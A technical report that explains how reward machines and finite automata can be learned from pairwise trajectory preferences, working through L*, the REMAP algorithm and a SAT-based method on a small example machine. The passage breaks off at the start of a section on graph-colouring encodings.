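# Inferring reward machines and finite automata from pairwise trajectory preferences

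## Reward machines, trajectory comparisons and automaton learning

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes the reward in a reinforcement-learning task from the events so far. It can therefore express tasks whose steps must happen in order, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it. Programmers usually write the machine by hand, but a few algorithms infer it from comparisons. A teacher, either a person or a program, compares two trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did) and says which is better or that they are equally good.

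Algorithms that infer reward machines and finite automata from trajectory preferences combine preference-based reinforcement learning with automaton learning. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to comparisons, usually a function that depends only on the current situation. Automaton learning identifies a finite-state machine by asking a teacher questions about its behaviour, but in the classical form the teacher judges one input at a time instead of comparing two. How much a comparison reveals about the machine depends on what the teacher means by "better", and the published algorithms make different assumptions about this.

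### Why the current state is not enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, moves to state s′ and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). By trial and error, it looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ ≤ 1 can reduce the weight of later rewards. The Markov property restricts the reward to depend only on the current step.

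Some ordinary tasks violate this restriction. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of rooms in which an agent must pick up coffee and take it to an office. Suppose the state is the agent's square, and the agent steps onto the office square twice from the same neighbouring square, once after visiting the coffee machine and once without visiting it. Since s, a and s′ are identical, r must be the same both times. If r is 1, the quickest way to get the reward is to skip the coffee, and if r is 0, the agent gets no reward for delivering it. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives a kitchen example in which the agent opens the freezer, takes something out and closes the door. Whether closing the door deserves a reward depends on what the agent did before.

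A programmer can add a "has coffee" flag to the state, and a reward machine is in effect a systematic way of adding such flags. The hard part is choosing which flags to add. Attaching the whole history to the state always makes the reward Markovian, but Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021) point out in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* that doing this naively makes the state space too large to compute with.

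Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine as a finite set U of machine states, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states, a transition function and a reward function. Its inputs are sets of propositions, yes-or-no facts such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". A labelling function supplied by the designer maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions true at that step. The transition function takes the current machine state and that set and returns the next machine state. In the simple version of the definition, the one that matters for learning from comparisons, the reward function takes the same two arguments and returns a number.

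For the coffee task, the machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee. Reaching the office from u₁ ends the episode with a reward of 1, while reaching it from u₀ gives no reward and leaves the machine in u₀. The rooms in the original example also contain decorations, and breaking one ends the episode without reward. The reward for reaching the office depends on the machine state, but it is Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, so standard methods such as Q-learning apply to those pairs. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for instance, attaches the reward to a pair of successive machine states and designates one accepting and one rejecting state.

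Toro Icarte and colleagues state exactly which reward functions a reward machine can express. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward function. Machines with more states can also express functions that depend on the history, as long as the history matters only through which of finitely many regular expressions it matches. No reward machine can give a reward that depends on exactly how many times the agent has visited a square, because that requires unbounded counting.

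### Words, outputs and the smallest machine

At each step, the automaton receives a *label*, the set of propositions true in the current environment state, rather than the state itself. A whole trajectory becomes a *word*, a finite sequence of labels. With k propositions there are 2ᵏ possible labels. The office grid has eight propositions and so 256 possible labels, but at most nine occur, because the agent's square makes at most one proposition true at a time.

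A *Mealy machine* attaches an output to each transition, and a reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are rewards. A *Moore machine* attaches an output to each state. Splitting each state of a Mealy machine according to the outputs on its incoming transitions turns it into a Moore machine, and moving each state's output onto its incoming transitions converts it back. The Moore machine has one extra output because it also assigns a value to the empty word. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which accepts or rejects each word, is a Moore machine with two outputs.

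The running example is a small Moore machine that Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) use in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* to illustrate REMAP, their algorithm for learning from comparisons. The machine has two input labels, a and b. It outputs 1 after any word made of zero or more a's followed by a single b (b, ab, aab and so on) and 0 after every other word. If the only proposition is "coffee delivered", then a is the empty label and b is the label in which the proposition holds.

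| State | Output | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | start | done |
| done | 1 | sink | sink |
| sink | 0 | sink | sink |

A *sink* is a state that no label leads out of. As a reward machine, the example needs only two states, "start", where a gives reward 0 and b gives reward 1, and "done", where the episode ends. The Moore machine needs the sink because it must assign an output to every word, including words that continue after the task ends. Hand-written reward machines often lack transitions for what happens after the task ends, so Hsiung and colleagues add a single absorbing HALT state before they run REMAP and remove it from the result.

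Two words can share a state if appending the same labels to both always gives the same output. The empty word and ba both have output 0, but appending b to each gives b, with output 1, and bab, with output 0, so the empty word and ba need different states. The words ba and bb can share a state because every continuation of either has output 0. Grouping all words this way gives three groups, so no machine with fewer than three states can give the same outputs. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result in 1957: a DFA for a language exists exactly when the number of groups is finite, and the smallest DFA has one state per group.

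Infinitely many automata fit any finite set of answers, so preferring the smallest gives a learner a definite target. In reinforcement learning, the target can still be ambiguous. Neider and colleagues note that several reward machines may encode the same reward function, because they can differ on words that no trajectory of the environment produces.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

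Most of the active algorithms in this area descend from L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, a learner asks two kinds of questions of a teacher that knows the target automaton. Angluin defined both kinds in general form in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a word belongs to the target language or, for a Moore machine, what the word's output is. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a word on which the proposal and the target disagree.

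The learner keeps its answers in an *observation table*. Rows correspond to prefixes, columns to suffixes, and each cell holds the output of the prefix followed by the suffix. Some of the prefixes stand for states. The rest are those same prefixes extended by one label, and they show where the transitions go. Words with equal rows are, on the evidence so far, in the same state. Before the learner can read an automaton off the table, the table must meet two conditions:

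- It is *closed* if the row of every one-label extension already appears among the state rows, so that each transition has somewhere to go.
- It is *consistent* if, whenever two state prefixes have equal rows, their extensions by any given label have equal rows too, so that each transition goes to one place only.

The learner adds a prefix when the table is not closed and a suffix when it is not consistent, then fills the new cells with membership queries.

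Hsiung and colleagues trace L* on the a…ab machine. The table starts with the empty word as its only state prefix and only suffix. Membership queries return 0 for the empty word, 0 for a and 1 for b. No state row matches the row of b, so the learner adds b to the state prefixes. The extensions ba and bb both return 0, which makes the table closed and consistent, and the learner proposes a two-state machine that returns to its start state after ba or bb. The teacher returns the counterexample bab, for which the proposed machine outputs 1 and the target outputs 0, and the learner adds bab and its prefixes to the state prefixes. The empty word and ba now have equal rows, but appending b gives 1 for the empty word and 0 for ba, so the table is inconsistent. The learner repairs it by adding b as a suffix.

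| Prefix | Output | Output after one more b |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 |
| bab | 0 | 0 |
| a (extension) | 0 | 1 |
| bb, baa, baba, babb (extensions) | 0 | 0 |

The three distinct rows correspond to the states start, done and sink, and the teacher accepts the second proposal. By this report's count, the final table covers fourteen different words, so the run takes fourteen membership queries and two equivalence queries.

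The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the machine. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* analyse a variant of L* that uses binary search to find the faulty step in a counterexample. For a target with m states, an alphabet of size |Σ| and counterexamples of length at most n, it needs at most m equivalence queries and m log n + m²(1 + |Σ|) membership queries. The alphabet term can be large for reward machines, because |Σ| is 2ᵏ when there are k propositions.

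Equivalence and membership queries are both demanding for a human teacher. Hardly anyone can certify an automaton by inspecting it, and in practice implementers replace the equivalence query with tests on sampled words. For membership queries, *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people mislabelled single examples more often than they misjudged comparisons. The same studies found comparisons easier to collect but less informative per answer. This trade-off is the practical reason to use a *preference query*, which asks which of two words is better or whether they are equally good. REMAP keeps the structure of L* but replaces membership queries with preference queries.

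### Solvers, and learning from observed rewards

Many of the algorithms use a general-purpose solver for part of the work. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, such as x + y > z over the rational numbers. When the constraints cannot all hold at once, a MaxSAT solver looks for values that maximize the total weight of the constraints satisfied.

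Neider and colleagues show how a solver can produce an automaton. For a fixed number of states n, they create one variable for every possible transition ("from state p, label l leads to state q") and one for every possible output, then add constraints that force the machine to reproduce the data. They start at n = 1 and add a state each time the solver finds no solution, so the first solution is a machine with the fewest states that can reproduce the data.

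Their data are *traces*, sequences of labels together with the reward the agent received at each step. Most earlier work on learning reward machines also used traces. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between training the agent on a guessed machine and revising the guess when a trace contradicts it. Since the SAT step scales poorly, they also offer a polynomial-time alternative that builds a tree-shaped machine from the traces and merges its states as long as the result still fits them. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, extend the constraint-solving approach to noisy rewards. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, use raw environment states and information about the agent's policy,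 without rewards, labels or machine states.

A trace of the word aba on the example machine gives three numbers, 0, 1 and 0. A preference query on two words of any length returns only one of three answers and no numbers, so a comparison-based learner has to compensate by reasoning about what its answers jointly imply.

Exact reasoning of that sort presupposes a teacher who never errs. The usual way to allow for error is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend on the difference between their scores. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) follows the standard practice for trajectories, in which the score is the total discounted reward R:

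P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting a reward function means finding the parameters that make the answers in the data most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the cross-entropy loss. The basic model has no "equally good" answer, even for two trajectories with the same total.

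### What "better" can mean

Behind every comparison lies an assumption about how the teacher ranks words, and the algorithms make three different ones.

Under *class comparison*, the teacher prefers x to y if x's final state has a higher output than y's, and calls them equal if the two outputs are the same. REMAP assumes class comparison. It suits a teacher who sorts trajectories into ordered grades, such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal, which Hsiung and colleagues suggest for vehicle manoeuvres.

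Under *return comparison*, the teacher ranks trajectories by the sum of the machine's outputs along each one. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) defines this for Moore-style machines and proposes an algorithm, QUINTIC, that can learn from it. A word of length k passes through k + 1 states, counting the initial one, so it produces k + 1 outputs. Its value is their sum, with or without a discount. This ranking matches what a reinforcement-learning agent maximises, and is the one researchers usually combine with the Bradley–Terry model.

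Shah and colleagues make the weakest assumption. Their target is a DFA that separates success from failure, and they allow a *partial order*, in which the teacher may also answer that two words are incomparable. Their one rule is that if x succeeds and y is at least as good as x, then y succeeds too. A failing word can therefore never rank above or equal to a succeeding one. The teacher may rank successes against each other, and failures against each other, by any criterion, such as speed or taste.

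These assumptions give different answers on the a…ab machine. The table, which is also this report's own calculation directly from the definitions, treats output 1 as success and shows the values of the two words in brackets.

| Words | Class comparison | Total, no discount | Total, γ = 0.9 | Partial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and ba | b better (1, 0) | equal (1, 1) | equal (0.9, 0.9) | b better, or incomparable |
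| a and ba | equal (0, 0) | ba better (0, 1) | ba better (0, 0.9) | any answer |
| ab and ba | ab better (1, 0) | equal (1, 1) | ba better (0.81, 0.9) | ab better, or incomparable |

The word b passes through start and done, with outputs 0 and 1, and ba continues into the sink, with outputs 0, 1 and 0. Compared by class, b is preferred because ba ends in a state with output 0. Compared by total, they tie because both outputs sum to 1. Either judgement is reasonable, depending on the task. If ba means "delivered the coffee, then stood still for a moment", most people would call it a tie, but if it means "delivered the coffee, then knocked it over", b should be preferred.

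The conflict is sharper in the last row, where discounting gives ba a higher return than ab because ba's reward arrives one step earlier, even though ba ends in failure and ab in success. A teacher who ranks by discounted return therefore breaks Shah and colleagues' rule on this machine. Ranking by return can be compatible with the rule when success means passing a threshold of return, as in their example of maze paths that succeed if they are short enough. No threshold works for this machine, since b and ba have equal total rewards and only b succeeds.

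The assumptions also differ in what the learner can infer from an answer. Under class comparison, "equally good" means that two particular states have the same output, which the learner can record as a fact. Under return comparison, a tie between ab and ba shows only that the outputs after a and ab have the same sum as those after b and ba. That equation has many solutions, and the learner may have to guess one and later retract it. Under the partial order, comparisons alone can never determine which words succeed, because every preference order is compatible with all words succeeding and with all words failing. Shah and colleagues' learner must therefore sometimes ask whether a single word succeeds.

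A learner that assumes the wrong kind of comparison can infer the wrong machine without detecting the error. Suppose the teacher ranks words by undiscounted total, but the learner treats the answers as comparisons of classes. On the a…ab machine, every word that contains a b has total 1, and every other word has total 0. These answers also fit a two-state class-comparison machine that outputs 1 from the first b onwards. The learner would settle on that machine, which has no sink and outputs 1 again at every step after the coffee has arrived, and no comparison would contradict it. The opposite mistake is easier to notice. If the learner assumes totals and the teacher ranks b above ba, the last step of ba must have a negative output. If the only outputs allowed are 0 and 1, the learner's solver reports that no machine fits.

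## REMAP: L* with preference queries in place of membership queries

When a teacher does rank words by class, most of L* carries over. REMAP, which Hsiung and colleagues first posted in 2023 and presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2025, keeps the table of prefixes and suffixes, the closedness and consistency checks, and the equivalence query. L* fills each cell of the table with the output of one word, but the answer "b is better than a" does not give the output of either word. REMAP therefore treats the outputs as unknowns. It works out the states and transitions from how the unknowns compare before choosing numbers for the unknowns.

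### A table of variables

In REMAP's *symbolic observation table*, each cell holds a variable for the output of the word formed by the cell's prefix followed by its suffix. Cells with the same word share a variable, so the prefix b with the empty suffix has the same variable as the empty prefix with the suffix b. The learner also keeps a list of constraints on the variables. If the teacher prefers b to a, the learner records that b's variable is greater than a's, and if the teacher calls them equally good, the learner records that the two variables are equal.

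Whenever the table grows, the learner creates a variable for each new word, ranks the new words with preference queries, and merges the variables that turn out to be equal. An early version of REMAP compared each new word with every other word in the table. The current version runs randomized quicksort on the new words, asking the teacher for each comparison, and then merges the result into the sorted list from earlier rounds. Sorting is enough because class comparison places all words on a single scale with ties, which Hsiung and colleagues call a total preorder. For example, if b beats a and a ties with ba, then b must beat ba, so the learner doesn't need to ask. With sorting, the number of questions grows roughly as N ln N for N words instead of as N².

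Merging equal variables is called *unification*, a term from logic for making expressions match by substitution. The learner sorts the variables into groups of equals and replaces each variable with its group's representative, both in the table and in the constraints. A new variable that equals a member of an existing group joins that group, and two groups merge when a member of one is found to equal a member of the other. Without this step, every word would have its own variable and no two rows could match, so the closedness and consistency checks, which rely on matching rows, would be useless. After unification, the table contains at most as many variables as the task has outputs, even if it covers hundreds of words.

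The sort ranks every word above, below or level with every other, so any two variables that remain separate are strictly ordered. The learner can therefore determine whether any two cells have equal outputs, even when both outputs are unknown.

Once the table is unified, closed and consistent, the learner reads off the states and transitions as in L*. The result is a *symbolic hypothesis*, a diagram of states and transitions with variables in place of outputs. It represents a family of automata that differ only in their outputs. REMAP chooses one by passing the constraints to the SMT solver Z3 and requiring each variable to take one of the task's possible outputs, which the teacher and learner both know from the start. For example, if the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the table contains two variables, p and q, with p < q, the solver may assign them 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2.

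The learner submits the chosen automaton in an equivalence query. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample. In the version that Hsiung and colleagues analyse, the teacher also returns the counterexample's true output. The learner adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the state prefixes, ranks the new words, assigns the true output to the counterexample's group, and repeats the checks.

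### The a…ab machine, learned from comparisons

Hsiung and colleagues trace REMAP with the same machine and counterexample as L*. The steps below follow their trace, but the counts of words and pairs are this report's own.

The table starts with the empty word as its only state prefix and only suffix, so the learner has to rank the empty word, a and b. The teacher rates a and the empty word equally and prefers b to both. The learner puts the empty word and a in one group, with variable p, and b in another, with variable q, where p < q. No state row matches the row of b, so the table is not closed, and the learner adds b to the state prefixes. This adds the words ba and bb to the table. Both tie with the empty word and join group p, so the table is now closed and consistent.

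The symbolic hypothesis has two states. In the state with output p, the label a leads back to the same state and b leads to the state with output q. From there, both labels lead back. The allowed outputs are 0 and 1, so the only solution to p < q is p = 0 and q = 1. This gives the same wrong machine that L* proposed. The teacher returns the counterexample bab, for which the machine outputs 1, and states that the true output is 0.

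The learner adds ba and bab to the state prefixes. Four new words enter the table (bab, baa, baba and babb), and all of them tie with the empty word. The teacher's feedback on bab fixes p at 0. The empty word and ba now have equal rows, since the only cell in each contains p. But appending b to them gives b, which is in group q, and bab, which is in group p, so the table is inconsistent. L* detects the same inconsistency by comparing the values 1 and 0. REMAP needs only the fact that q and p differ, which it had established before any value was fixed.

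Adding b as a suffix fixes this and brings in five more words. The word ab ties with b and joins group q. The other four (bbb, baab, babab and babbb) join group p.

| Prefix | Variable of the word | Variable after one more b |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | p | q |
| b | q | p |
| ba | p | p |
| bab | p | p |
| a (extension) | p | q |
| bb, baa, baba, babb (extensions) | p | p |

The three distinct rows are start, done and sink. Since p = 0 and p < q, the solver sets q to 1, and the teacher accepts the machine.

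REMAP built the same table as L*, with the same fourteen words, and needed the same two equivalence queries. L* learned all fourteen outputs from the teacher, while REMAP learned only the output of bab, which was redundant because p < q had already determined the values. REMAP instead had to rank the fourteen words, which form 91 pairs, though sorting them does not require comparing every pair.

### Why the result is minimal and why the algorithm stops

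Hsiung and colleagues prove that each hypothesis is as small as the teacher's answers allow. If two state prefixes have different rows, then for some suffix e, one row holds a variable p and the other holds a different variable q. Because separate variables are strictly ordered, every machine that agrees with the teacher's answers must give different outputs after the two prefixes followed by e. A machine that put both prefixes in the same state would reach the same state after e and give the same output, so the prefixes need different states. Any machine that agrees with the answers therefore needs at least as many states as the table has distinct rows, and the hypothesis has exactly that many.

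They also adapt one of Angluin's proofs for L* to show that any machine that agrees with the answers and has no more states than the hypothesis must have the same diagram, and can differ only in the numbers that the solver chose. The smallest correct machine agrees with every answer, so no hypothesis has more states than it does, and the machine that the teacher finally accepts is minimal.

If the teacher's check is exact, REMAP cannot return a wrong machine, because it stops only when the teacher finds no counterexample. The proof that it does stop tracks the number of states in the hypothesis and the number of groups whose output the teacher has fixed through feedback. Each counterexample increases at least one of these numbers. Hsiung and colleagues prove this by cases, according to whether the counterexample was already in the table and which group it joins.

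- **The automaton sent the counterexample to a state of the right group.** The solver must then have chosen the wrong number for that group. The teacher cannot have fixed the group's output earlier, since the solver would have had to use it. The feedback fixes it now.
- **The automaton sent the counterexample to a state of the wrong group.** Every automaton from the old table has the same transitions and so makes the same mistake, whatever numbers the solver chooses. The next hypothesis must agree with the old answers as well as the new ones, and every machine that does so without coming from the old table has more states.

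The number of states never exceeds the number in the smallest correct machine, and the number of fixed outputs never exceeds the number of possible outputs. Both limits are finite, so REMAP must stop, and the number of equivalence queries it makes is at most the sum of the two limits minus one.

In the a…ab run, bab belongs to group p, but the two-state machine sent it to the state with output q. This was a mistake in the diagram, so the next hypothesis had three states. The teacher's feedback also determined the value of p, but the learner was never told the value of q. Hsiung and colleagues note that REMAP can finish before it reaches both limits if the diagram is complete and the solver's remaining choices happen to be right.

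The argument assumes that the teacher can always find a counterexample if there is one, and that its answers come from a single consistent ranking by class. Hsiung and colleagues also prove a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for teachers that check a hypothesis only on sampled words.

### The tests and the repaired benchmarks

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from two grid worlds common in reward-machine research. Four tasks came from OfficeWorld, where an agent might have to bring paper to a desk without hitting an obstacle, and ten from CraftWorld, where it collects materials and makes things from them. The teacher was a program with access to the true machine, and it answered preference queries by comparing classes.

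REMAP is proven to return the correct machine when equivalence queries are exact, so for that setting Hsiung and colleagues measured how many queries it made. They measured correctness in separate runs, 100 per task, in which the teacher checked each hypothesis only on sampled words. The share of correct machines approached 100% as the teacher sampled more words. Both sets of tests show that REMAP can finish on machines of this size. They provide little evidence about human teachers, because all the answers came from a simulated teacher that was never inconsistent.

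Hsiung and colleagues had to add an absorbing HALT state after every terminal state in the benchmarks' reward machines before the teacher could use them. They deleted this state after learning. Where several labels in a learned machine led from one state to the same next state with the same reward, they merged the transitions into one and simplified its condition to a short logical formula.

Completing the machines also gives the teacher more to judge. In the a…ab run, ten of the fourteen words continue after the first b, when the task is over. A program can rank these words because the completed machine gives each an output, but a person would have to compare episodes that could never take place, such as one in which the agent delivers the coffee, waits and delivers it again. The person would also have to rate these episodes no higher than one in which nothing happened.

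The other repair removed nondeterminism from the machines for CraftWorld tasks 5 to 10. The usual cause was a pair of subgoals, A and B, that the agent could complete in either order. From q₁, completing A led to q₂ and completing B led to q₃, and completing the remaining subgoal then led to q₄. If A and B were both true at the same step, both transitions out of q₁ applied, and the machine did not specify which to take. Hsiung and colleagues restricted the move to q₂ to steps where A holds without B, and the move to q₃ to steps where B holds without A. For steps where both hold, they added a state, q₅, from which the machine moves to q₄ the next time either A or B is true.

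With this fix, as in the original, the machine reaches q₄ only after two events. Another deterministic fix would have been to send the agent straight from q₁ to q₄ when both subgoals hold. The teacher judged REMAP's hypotheses against the version with the extra state, so the six repaired targets are somewhat larger than the machines the benchmark's designers wrote.

### One scale, many ties and no retractions

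In the converted reward machine, the output of the state where a word ends is the reward for the word's last step. Under class comparison, the simulated teacher therefore preferred whichever word earned more on its last step and ignored all earlier rewards. An agent that delivered the coffee and then took one more step ranked equal to one that never found it. Looking only at the final grade is reasonable for a person who grades whole manoeuvres as safe or dangerous, but much less reasonable as a model of how people compare two attempts at a task.

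The model also requires many exact ties. Of the fourteen words in the a…ab run, twelve have output 0 and two have output 1, so 67 of the 91 possible pairs are ties. A teacher who slightly prefers one failure to another, perhaps because it was shorter, would violate this requirement, and REMAP would infer that the two failures have different outputs. If a later answer contradicts this inference, the constraints may have no solution. If none does, the learner may add a state or a grade that the task does not need.

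Hsiung and colleagues call REMAP's preference model "simplistic" in the paper on their later algorithm, QUINTIC, and explain why REMAP depends on it. REMAP unifies variables *greedily*, which means it merges two variables as soon as it finds them equal and never reconsiders. This is safe only if the comparisons always settle whether two variables are equal. Class comparisons do, but comparisons of total reward can leave some pairs undecided. As this explanation predicts, QUINTIC encountered no undecided pairs when Hsiung and colleagues ran it with class comparisons.

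Greedy merging also explains why REMAP needs consistent answers. If the teacher mistakenly calls two words equal, the learner fuses their groups, and every word that later ties with either one joins the fused group. REMAP has no procedure for splitting a group. Hsiung and colleagues guarantee a solution to the constraints only if the teacher's preferences are consistent, and they leave inconsistency and more realistic preference models to future work. *PALS*, a more recent extension of L* by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, learns policies for games, rather than reward machines, from a preference oracle that can change as queries accumulate. A search procedure looks for deviations that the oracle prefers to the current hypothesis, and a safety layer corrects the oracle when the hypothesis breaks a safety rule.

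### Whether feedback brings the labels back

Preference queries are attractive mainly because the teacher does not have to assign a number to any trajectory. But when REMAP's teacher rejects a hypothesis, it gives the true output of the counterexample, which is what a membership query would have returned. Hsiung and colleagues call this *strong feedback*, and REMAP's proofs assume it. Under *weak feedback*, the teacher says only that the hypothesis's output for the counterexample is wrong. An intermediate form of feedback might narrow the true output to a smaller set of values.

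Hsiung and colleagues reply that REMAP searches the possible symbolic machines using preference information alone, and uses the numbers only to choose a concrete machine from the family that each diagram represents. The worked run supports this. The learner detected the missing state because q and p differed, and it would have done so even if the teacher had returned bab without a value. REMAP also receives few labels, at most one for each rejected hypothesis, while L* needs one for every word in its table.

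The numbers do matter when the comparisons leave the solver a choice. Suppose the possible outputs on the a…ab task were 0, 1 and 2, although the true machine uses only 0 and 1. REMAP would learn the same diagram from the same comparisons, but the solver could set p and q to 0 and 1, to 0 and 2, or to 1 and 2. No further comparison could decide between these, because all three put the words in the same order. If instead the true machine uses every possible output, the order is enough once the learner has found all the groups, because the lowest group must have the lowest output, the next group the next lowest, and so on. Even then, some of the numerical information comes from the designer's list of possible outputs rather than from the comparisons.

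Weak feedback would also let REMAP terminate, though perhaps after more equivalence queries. The termination argument above extends to this case (the extension is this report's, not Hsiung and colleagues'). If the automaton sent the counterexample to a state of the wrong group, the next hypothesis has more states, whether or not the true output is known. If it sent the counterexample to a state of the right group, the feedback rules out one value for that group. There are finitely many groups and values, so the process must end. The number of extra queries depends on the number of possible outputs. With ten possible outputs, strong feedback settles a group's value at once, whereas weak feedback may eliminate the nine wrong values one at a time. Each elimination requires another equivalence query, the kind of query a person is least able to answer.

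The QUINTIC paper tests both kinds of feedback on 25 target machines, with 100 runs per target for each variant of the algorithm. QUINTIC learned all 25. Strong feedback tended to reduce solver time compared with weak feedback, but it did not necessarily reduce the number of conjectures about which variables were equal. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a constraint giving a word's exact value does not always have fewer solutions than one excluding a single value. The result on conjectures has limited bearing on REMAP, which makes no such conjectures. The tests that combined class comparisons with weak feedback are more relevant, because in them a closely related algorithm learned these machines without being given the value of any word.

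Even weak feedback assumes that the teacher knows the numerical scale, since judging an output of 2 to be wrong for a word requires some idea of what 2 means. A teacher who can only compare words would need a different standard for accepting a hypothesis. Hsiung and colleagues define one, called *order-respecting* equivalence. For every pair of words, the machine's outputs must be equal if the teacher is indifferent, and otherwise the better word must have the higher output. A natural counterexample would be a pair that the machine ranks wrongly, which the teacher can report without using a number. Hsiung and colleagues then work with exact equivalence instead, on the ground that a machine with exactly the right outputs also orders every pair correctly.

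| What the teacher returns when it rejects a machine | What the teacher must know | What the learner can conclude about outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample and its true output (strong feedback) | The exact value of that word | The value of the word's whole group |
| Counterexample and the fact that the proposed output is wrong (weak feedback) | Whether a given value fits that word | One value excluded for the group |
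| Two words that the machine ranks wrongly (order-respecting equivalence) | Which of the two is better, or that they tie | Only how the outputs compare |

The converse does not hold, because a machine can order every pair of words correctly and still have the wrong outputs. The order may be enough if the outputs are only grades of safety, but a reinforcement-learning agent adds the outputs together, so their values matter too. Suppose that one route earns 1 at each of three steps, while another earns 0, 0 and then the highest output. If the highest output is 2, the agent should take the first route, which earns 3 instead of 2. If it is 10, the agent should take the second. Two machines that differ only in whether this output is 2 or 10 order all words identically, so a teacher who checked only the order would accept either one, even if the agent then learned to take the wrong route.

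## SAT-based learning that chooses between labels and comparisons

REMAP needs a teacher who places all words on one scale and rates all failures equally. The method of Shah and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Neuro-symbolic Systems (NeuS) in 2025, requires neither. Their learner looks for a DFA that separates success from failure. At each step it asks either a membership query or a preference query, depending on how much effort each takes the teacher and how much each is likely to reveal. Researchers usually call the answer to a membership query a label, but we call it a *verdict* because "label" already means an input symbol here.

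### What one comparison can rule out

The rule that a failing word never ranks above or level with a succeeding one has a compact form. Write x ⪯ y if the teacher rates y at least as good as x, and let φ(x) be 1 if x succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the teacher calls the two words incomparable, neither x ⪯ y nor y ⪯ x holds. Shah and colleagues call the relation ⪯, which must be reflexive and transitive, a *membership-respecting preference* if, for all words x and y,

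x ⪯ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

By the rule, if the teacher rates y at least as good as x, the learner can rule out every automaton that accepts x and rejects y. The table shows which candidate automata remain after each answer, based on whether they accept or reject x and y.

| Answer | Rejects both | Accepts only y | Accepts only x | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y is better | survives | survives | out | survives |
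| x is better | survives | out | survives | survives |
| equally good | survives | out | out | survives |
| incomparable | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| "x succeeds" (membership query) | out | out | survives | survives |

A strict preference between two words excludes one of the four possible combinations of their labels, while a tie excludes two, as does a label for one of the words. A teacher who almost never calls two words equal therefore gives this learner less information per answer than one who often reports ties.

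If each of two candidates accepts a word in the pair that the other rejects, the teacher's answer is certain to eliminate at least one candidate, unless the teacher calls the words incomparable. For example, the a…ab machine accepts ab and rejects ba, while a rival that accepts one b followed by any number of a's does the opposite. A preference for ab eliminates the rival, a preference for ba eliminates the a…ab machine, and a tie eliminates both.

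No such pair exists when one candidate accepts everything that the other accepts and more. For example, if the second candidate accepts every word that contains a b, it accepts both b and ba, while the a…ab machine accepts only b, so a preference for b over ba eliminates neither. A comparison between two failures might still help. If the a…ab machine is correct and the teacher prefers a (the robot did nothing) to ba (it delivered the coffee and knocked it over), the larger candidate is eliminated because it accepts ba and rejects a. But a teacher who gives partial credit for the delivery would prefer ba to a, and the larger candidate would remain. The rule allows both preferences, and the learner cannot know in advance which one its teacher has.

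### Why comparisons need a few verdicts

Comparisons can never rule out the automata that accept every word or no words, and they usually leave many others possible too. Suppose a teacher ranks 100 words strictly from worst to best. The rule allows 101 ways to divide them into failures below a cut-off and successes above it. Comparing the same words again cannot locate the cut-off, but binary search finds it with at most seven membership queries.

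Research on classifiers divides the work between labels and comparisons in the same way. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that comparisons reduce learning a classifier to learning a threshold. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) describes a procedure that sorts n items with on the order of n log n comparisons, then locates the threshold with on the order of log n labels. For classes separated by a flat boundary, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, prove that roughly log n queries, counting both labels and comparisons, can reveal all n labels under assumptions such as a wide margin around the boundary. Without those assumptions, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows in proportion to n.

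An automaton learner faces two further difficulties. Its teacher may leave pairs unranked, in which case there is no single scale to search. Also, correct labels for 100 words do not determine how the automaton classifies all the others.

A learner that always chooses the smallest automaton consistent with its data needs verdicts as well as comparisons from the start. With comparisons alone, it would never propose a second state, because a one-state automaton that rejects everything satisfies any set of comparisons. It needs at least one known success and one known failure. Either can come from a membership query or from a counterexample, whose true verdict is the opposite of the proposed automaton's.

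### Automaton identification as graph colouring

A partial order does not sort words into groups of equals, so the learner cannot use it to fill an L*-style table. Shah and colleagues use a SAT solver to find a DFA that fits all the answers. They build on the SAT encoding in Heule and Verwer's *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, which handles only labels.

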